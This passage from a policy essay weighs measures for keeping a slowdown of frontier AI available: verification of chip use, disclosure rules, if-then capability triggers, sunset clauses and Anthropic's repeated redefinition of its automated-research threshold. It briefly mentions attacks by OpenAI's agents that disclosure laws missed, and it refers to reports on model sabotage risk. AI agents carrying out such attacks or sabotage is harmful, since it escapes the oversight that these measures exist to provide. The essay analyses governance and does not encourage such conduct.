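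The letter's modest request attracted people who disagree about whether to slow down at all. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doesn't know whether a slowdown will be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, found the letter too soft. Soares said that if engineers were arguing over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Someone who already believes the danger is that high gains little from keeping a slowdown available as an option, because they think governments should be using it now.

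Winter and Bullock say governments should spend political capital on preparation as freely as money. The money is easy to justify. The Institute for Progress (IFP) responded to the letter with 23 recommendations, one of which would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. If advanced AI could cause a $10 trillion loss, that budget would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of the loss by one in 120,000. Winter and Bullock say Britain's AISI already gets about ten times as much funding as CAISI.

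Political capital is scarcer than money. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Legislators who have just voted for a bigger testing office may feel that they have dealt with AI, and Kingdon found that this is one reason policy windows close. A measure that costs taxpayers very little can therefore use up the chance to pass a stronger one.

IFP proposes five criteria for choosing early measures. They should:

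- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be cheap, or useful anyway, if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

A larger CAISI meets these criteria fairly well. So does IFP's proposal to spend $80 million a year looking for new pathogens in samples from travellers, hospitals and wastewater, which would also help against natural epidemics. A pause that bound only American companies would fail the fourth criterion. But the criteria favour measures that few people would object to, so a measure can meet all five and still be too weak to address the danger.

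### Checking what a rival's chips are doing

If the United States and China agreed to limit automated AI research, each would want proof that the other was complying. IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce a domestic limit by threatening legal action. But an international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, because inspectors can't easily tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. It is much easier to check whether a data centre is running at all, so without better technology, governments might have to choose between a complete pause and no agreement.

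Researchers are working on several ways to check whether each side is keeping an agreement. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which hints at whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Security features inside chips could confirm what the chips had run. A trusted AI system could read one side's confidential records, report only whether that side had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

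Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of computing jobs and compare the results with what the other side had declared. If a share $s$ of the jobs breaks the agreement and inspectors check $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 2% of jobs break the agreement, checking 100 gives an 87% chance of catching at least one, and checking 200 gives 98%. This assumes that a check always recognises a forbidden job. Checking declared sites also can't find data centres that a country never declared, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to track chips and look for hidden sites.

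None of these methods is mature, and IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on them. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP recommends that government, industry and charities form a consortium to build such clusters, hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify.

Arms control illustrates the risk of leaving work on verification until negotiations begin. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Diplomats didn't finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Governments that try to control the pace of AI development before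 they have working verification methods may also have to leave out whatever they can't check.

### Who holds the new powers

A government with more power over AI may use that power too soon or for the wrong purpose. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument for radical optionality, acknowledges that regulators who are given new powers may start looking for reasons to use them. Bullock can't promise that nobody will abuse these powers, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator to an unprepared one if the public suddenly demands action.

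Winter and Bullock limit this risk by leaving broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for positions it had taken in contract negotiations, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They concede that a president might need to do the same things quickly in a real emergency. Most of their recommendations are harder to use against a company. An official could misuse safety test results, but a testing office can't stop a developer from working.

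Leaving out the power to act creates the opposite problem. If a dangerous model appears, a well-informed agency without legal authority can only warn people and wait for Congress. Even an agency with authority may not use it, since a president who considers the danger a hoax could tell CAISI to do nothing.

A statute could separate recognising a danger from responding to it. It could require CAISI to publish its test results, and certain results could give the Commerce Secretary a fixed time either to act or to explain to Congress why not. A determined president could still refuse to act, but would have to do so openly.

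### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that governments that want evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence. These are process rules, which require developers to test, document or report what they are doing. Substantive rules restrict what developers may do, for example by banning a type of model. A legislator who doesn't know whether frontier models are dangerous has reason both to hold off on a ban and to require test results.

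Casper and his co-authors also warn that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, as they were in disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels. If a government won't act without evidence that only companies hold, those companies can delay regulation by withholding the evidence.

In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also wanted governments to protect outside researchers from lawsuits or account bans when they search in good faith for flaws. Outside researchers matter because they can find flaws that a company didn't think to look for.

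The worked example gives a rough idea of what better evidence is worth. A government that waited for evidence that was right 80% of the time could expect 27.2 if the window stayed open. If disclosure rules raised the accuracy to 90%, it could expect 33.6, and its longest worthwhile wait would rise from 18 months to about 25. Disclosure rules are therefore most useful to people who want to wait, although those people often oppose new rules.

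These rules can require very little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the quarterly reports proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Companies that commented on the proposal asked for changes to the details but didn't object to the basic idea. A disclosure law can also take effect quickly, as California's SB 53 did about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. But officials need longer to learn how to interpret and secure the information they receive. For this reason, Winter and Bullock would have states require public disclosures and leave confidential reports to the federal government.

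A disclosure rule fails if it requires companies to report the wrong facts. SB 53 did not cover the attacks by OpenAI's agents for this reason, and IFP notes that New York's RAISE Act would not have covered them either. The original FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models that only their own staff use. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, specifically covers unreleased models that can speed up AI research.

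IFP wants Congress to make companies disclose how they manage risks, but it would leave an important gap by keeping other disclosures voluntary, including how much better companies' private models are than their public ones and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. These facts would help show how large the American lead is and whether a takeoff has begun. Confidential reports to CAISI would give the government this information and protect trade secrets better than publication would.

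Promising to collect evidence can also replace action, as it did with leaded petrol. When a legislature passes the disclosure rule, it could reduce this risk by setting a date for the next decision and stating what kind of result would justify going further.

### Deciding on a trigger in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated threshold is crossed. It needs a threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It also needs a test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold, and a response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to training.

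Conditional commitments are attractive because people can agree on a trigger without agreeing on how likely it is to be reached. Someone who expects AI never to reach the threshold gives up little by promising to stop there. IFP wants to define pacing by such a trigger. If automated AI research crossed a carefully chosen threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power away from the riskiest research and into safety work or services for customers. IFP recommends that CAISI start writing guidelines now, including thresholds and plans for keeping companies commercially viable during the change.

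The test has to give a warning early enough for the response to work. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The buffer was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. In an illustration in the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If AI doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the buffer would last less than five months.

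Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be. It also lengthened the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests. That was a sensible reason, but during a takeoff a model could improve by more than the old buffer allowed for between two rounds.

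### What happened near Anthropic's thresholds

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since the first version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), so Anthropic's experience is the best available test of whether such promises hold.

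The commitment worked reasonably well for weapons that people already know how to make. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision of Anthropic's policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

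But Anthropic never found out whether its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, the company has more powerful models. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it couldn't persuade anyone with evidence this weak.

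The threshold for automated AI research caused more trouble, because Anthropic kept changing it.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into a lower level (doing an entry-level researcher's job) and a higher one (dramatically speeding up progress) |
| February 10, 2026 | Said its new model was below the lower level, but that this was getting harder to establish |
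| February 24, 2026 | Dropped the lower level and the detailed safety argument it required |
| April 2026 | Specified that the rate of AI progress has to double, rather than researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown caused by something else |

The February 10 statement is in Anthropic's public log of changes, where the company also wrote that it had relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold that had become so hard to rule out.

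Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the revision for about a year, denies that a sudden rise in danger prompted it, but also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or pause unilaterally, a great sacrifice that, in Karnofsky's view, would have brought the public little benefit. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

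A hypothetical example shows why the size of the response matters. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost a company 5, a pause would cost it 100, and doing nothing about a dangerous model would cost the company 50 and the public another 1,000. The company should adopt the safeguards if it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. It would not pause even if it were certain of the danger, because a pause would cost it more than its own share of the harm. For society as a whole, a pause would be worthwhile even if the chance of danger were slightly below 10%.

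A company in this position has a reason to dispute the test or redefine the threshold, whatever its intentions. More precise thresholds would help a little, but the company would still be judging a test that it would lose heavily by failing. An outside assessor with access to the company's models would have less reason to get the answer wrong. Smaller steps would also help, since a company is more likely to admit crossing a line that costs it 5 than one that costs it 100.

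Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to pause whenever it can't make its models safe enough. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes the same promise if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk, in which case it will match them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one is careless. That is roughly when a voluntary pause would hurt a company most and protect the public least, but the situation is also very dangerous.

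In return, Anthropic publishes safety goals and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that the revision makes releasing a dangerous model more likely, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

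Some commenters on Karnofsky's post objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. One said that Anthropic employees had described the policy on more than a dozen occasions as binding them to the mast. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and that rigid promises can lock a company into work that does little for safety. Companies should be able to correct a bad threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the company benefits from the change.

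A law can make this somewhat easier. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and to give reasons when they make a significant change, but it doesn't stop them from weakening a framework. A threshold in a statute or an agency's rule would be harder for a company to change, although the company could still lobby against enforcement.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters therefore need a majority to keep the law, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until opponents win a majority to repeal it. The clause is easy to write and can persuade doubtful legislators to accept an early rule, because they know it will lapse by default.

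Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline led to a debate, but Congress scaled back little and made 14 of the provisions permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump couldn't agree on terms.

The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years. An evaluation for the Justice Department that year found it too early to judge the ban's effect on gun violence, because people could still legally own and sell the large stock of high-capacity magazines made before it. An AI law could also expire too soon to be judged if its duties start late. If most of them start 18 months after the law passes and it expires after three years, legislators will have at most 18 months of experience with them when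 they vote on renewal.

The rough rates estimated earlier for federal AI legislation imply that a window open today has about a 46% chance of being open in three years. If renewal were as hard as passing a new law, a necessary law would be more likely to lapse than to survive. Renewal is probably easier, because an approaching deadline forces leaders to schedule a vote and companies will have adapted to the law by then. Congress could make renewal easier still by guaranteeing a vote that senators can't filibuster, as it already does for resolutions that overturn new agency rules.

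A sunset clause suits a restriction better than a duty to report. If a limit on training expires by accident, Congress can still use companies' reports to see what they are doing and decide whether to restore the limit. It would lose that evidence if the reporting duty expired too.

### Definitions that an agency can change

Legislators can also keep a law in force and let an agency update the parts most likely to become outdated. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that set a minimum training cost of $100 million for the models it covered. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run had reportedly cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the cost threshold, while an agency with authority over the threshold could have changed it by issuing a new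 rule.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 left more of the definition to a regulator. Legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill wouldn't apply to them. The drawback of this measure is that giving the government flexibility creates uncertainty for companies.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the Act's most powerful category of models. But the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and the Commission can't change that by itself. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has created a new one and taken on duties for it. SB 53 delegates less, since a state department has to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them.

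An agency can use the same flexibility to weaken a law. A hostile administration could raise a threshold until the law covered no company. Legislators could prevent this by fixing a minimum set of covered companies in the statute and allowing the agency only to add to it. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies settle major questions without clear instructions from Congress, so the statute would have to spell out what the agency may change.

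### Planning the replacement

Water engineers have a method for estimating when a policy will need replacing, described in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013) by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, such as a certain rise in sea level. They estimate when those conditions could arrive in different scenarios, which gives the measure a "sell-by date", and map out what could replace it. Then they monitor the conditions and revise the dates.

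London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind. The Environment Agency expects to need a new or upgraded Thames Barrier by 2070 and intends to choose a design by 2040, because planning and building it will take decades. When the agency reviewed the plan in 2023, it moved the date for raising some riverside defences from 2065 to 2050.

The latest date for a decision is therefore

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{fail}} - b - r$$

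where $t_{\text{fail}}$ is when the present policy stops working, $b$ is how long the replacement takes to build, and $r$ is how long people take to recognise that they need it. This subtraction gives uncomfortable results for AI. President Biden's computing threshold began to miss highly capable models 11 months after he signed the order, when OpenAI released o1-mini. If a replacement took a year, officials would have had to start on it a month before the signing.

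The same reasoning applies to a slowdown that depends on the American lead. Suppose the lead is eight months and shrinks by one month every quarter, and the United States needs a lead of at least six months to slow down alone. It will lose that option in six months. If an agreement with China that both sides can verify takes two years to prepare, the United States should have started preparing it 18 months ago. Starting late would still shorten the period in which it could neither slow down alone nor rely on an agreement.

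Conditions are harder to monitor in AI than in flood planning, where anyone can read a tide gauge and sea level rises slowly. A new AI model can change the situation in a day. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds suggests that regulators would often disagree about whether AI had reached a given condition. They could partly avoid this by tying decisions to events that are easier to observe, such as the release of an open-weight model that passes a particular test, even if these events are only a rough guide to the danger.

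### What still works after each closing

Governments may, at different times, lose their leverage over the chip supply, their lead in AI and the political opportunity to act. Some early measures would still be useful after all three were gone, while others depend on one of them.

| Measure | If the chokepoint wears out | If the lead disappears | If the political window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Still works | Still works | Needs yearly funding |
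| Verification technology | Harder to use, because hidden chips are harder to count | More valuable | Donors and companies can continue some of it |
| Detecting new pathogens | Still works | Still works | Needs yearly funding |
| Disclosure rules | Still work | Still work for domestic companies | Existing rules stay, new ones need states or voluntary action |
| A company's own if-then promise | Still works | May no longer apply | Continues, but the company can rewrite it |
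| A trigger written into law | Still works | Weaker unless rivals accept it too | Stays in force if it has already passed |

If the United States has no lead over China, it can slow down safely only if China does too, which makes verification more valuable. But verification also becomes harder as China makes more of its own chips, because American officials can count the chips Nvidia sells but have to estimate how many Huawei produces. A programme to develop verification therefore has to start while China still relies on foreign chip suppliers, even though governments may need it most after that reliance ends.

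The last column can help Congress decide what to do if it has only a short time to act. Donors could start IFP's verification consortium without the government, although IFP thinks official involvement will probably be crucial to its success. States can require disclosures, and companies can allow outside testing. Only Congress can give a federal agency lasting power to limit development. Winter and Bullock's plan would build capacity before granting such powers, which makes sense if Congress can act again later. If it can't, granting a power like the one in the SAFE AI Act, with a narrow trigger and a review date, may be better than only increasing the budget.

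None of the measures in the table preserves the lead. IFP recognises this and also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools to give the United States more time. Those controls are harder to reverse than a decision to hire testers.

Software repairs and stockpiles of medical equipment stay useful even if every rival catches up, but they also take time. IFP estimated in 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to make wide use of a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, leaving about four months to prepare. GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that Lambert judged comparable, was available by the autumn.
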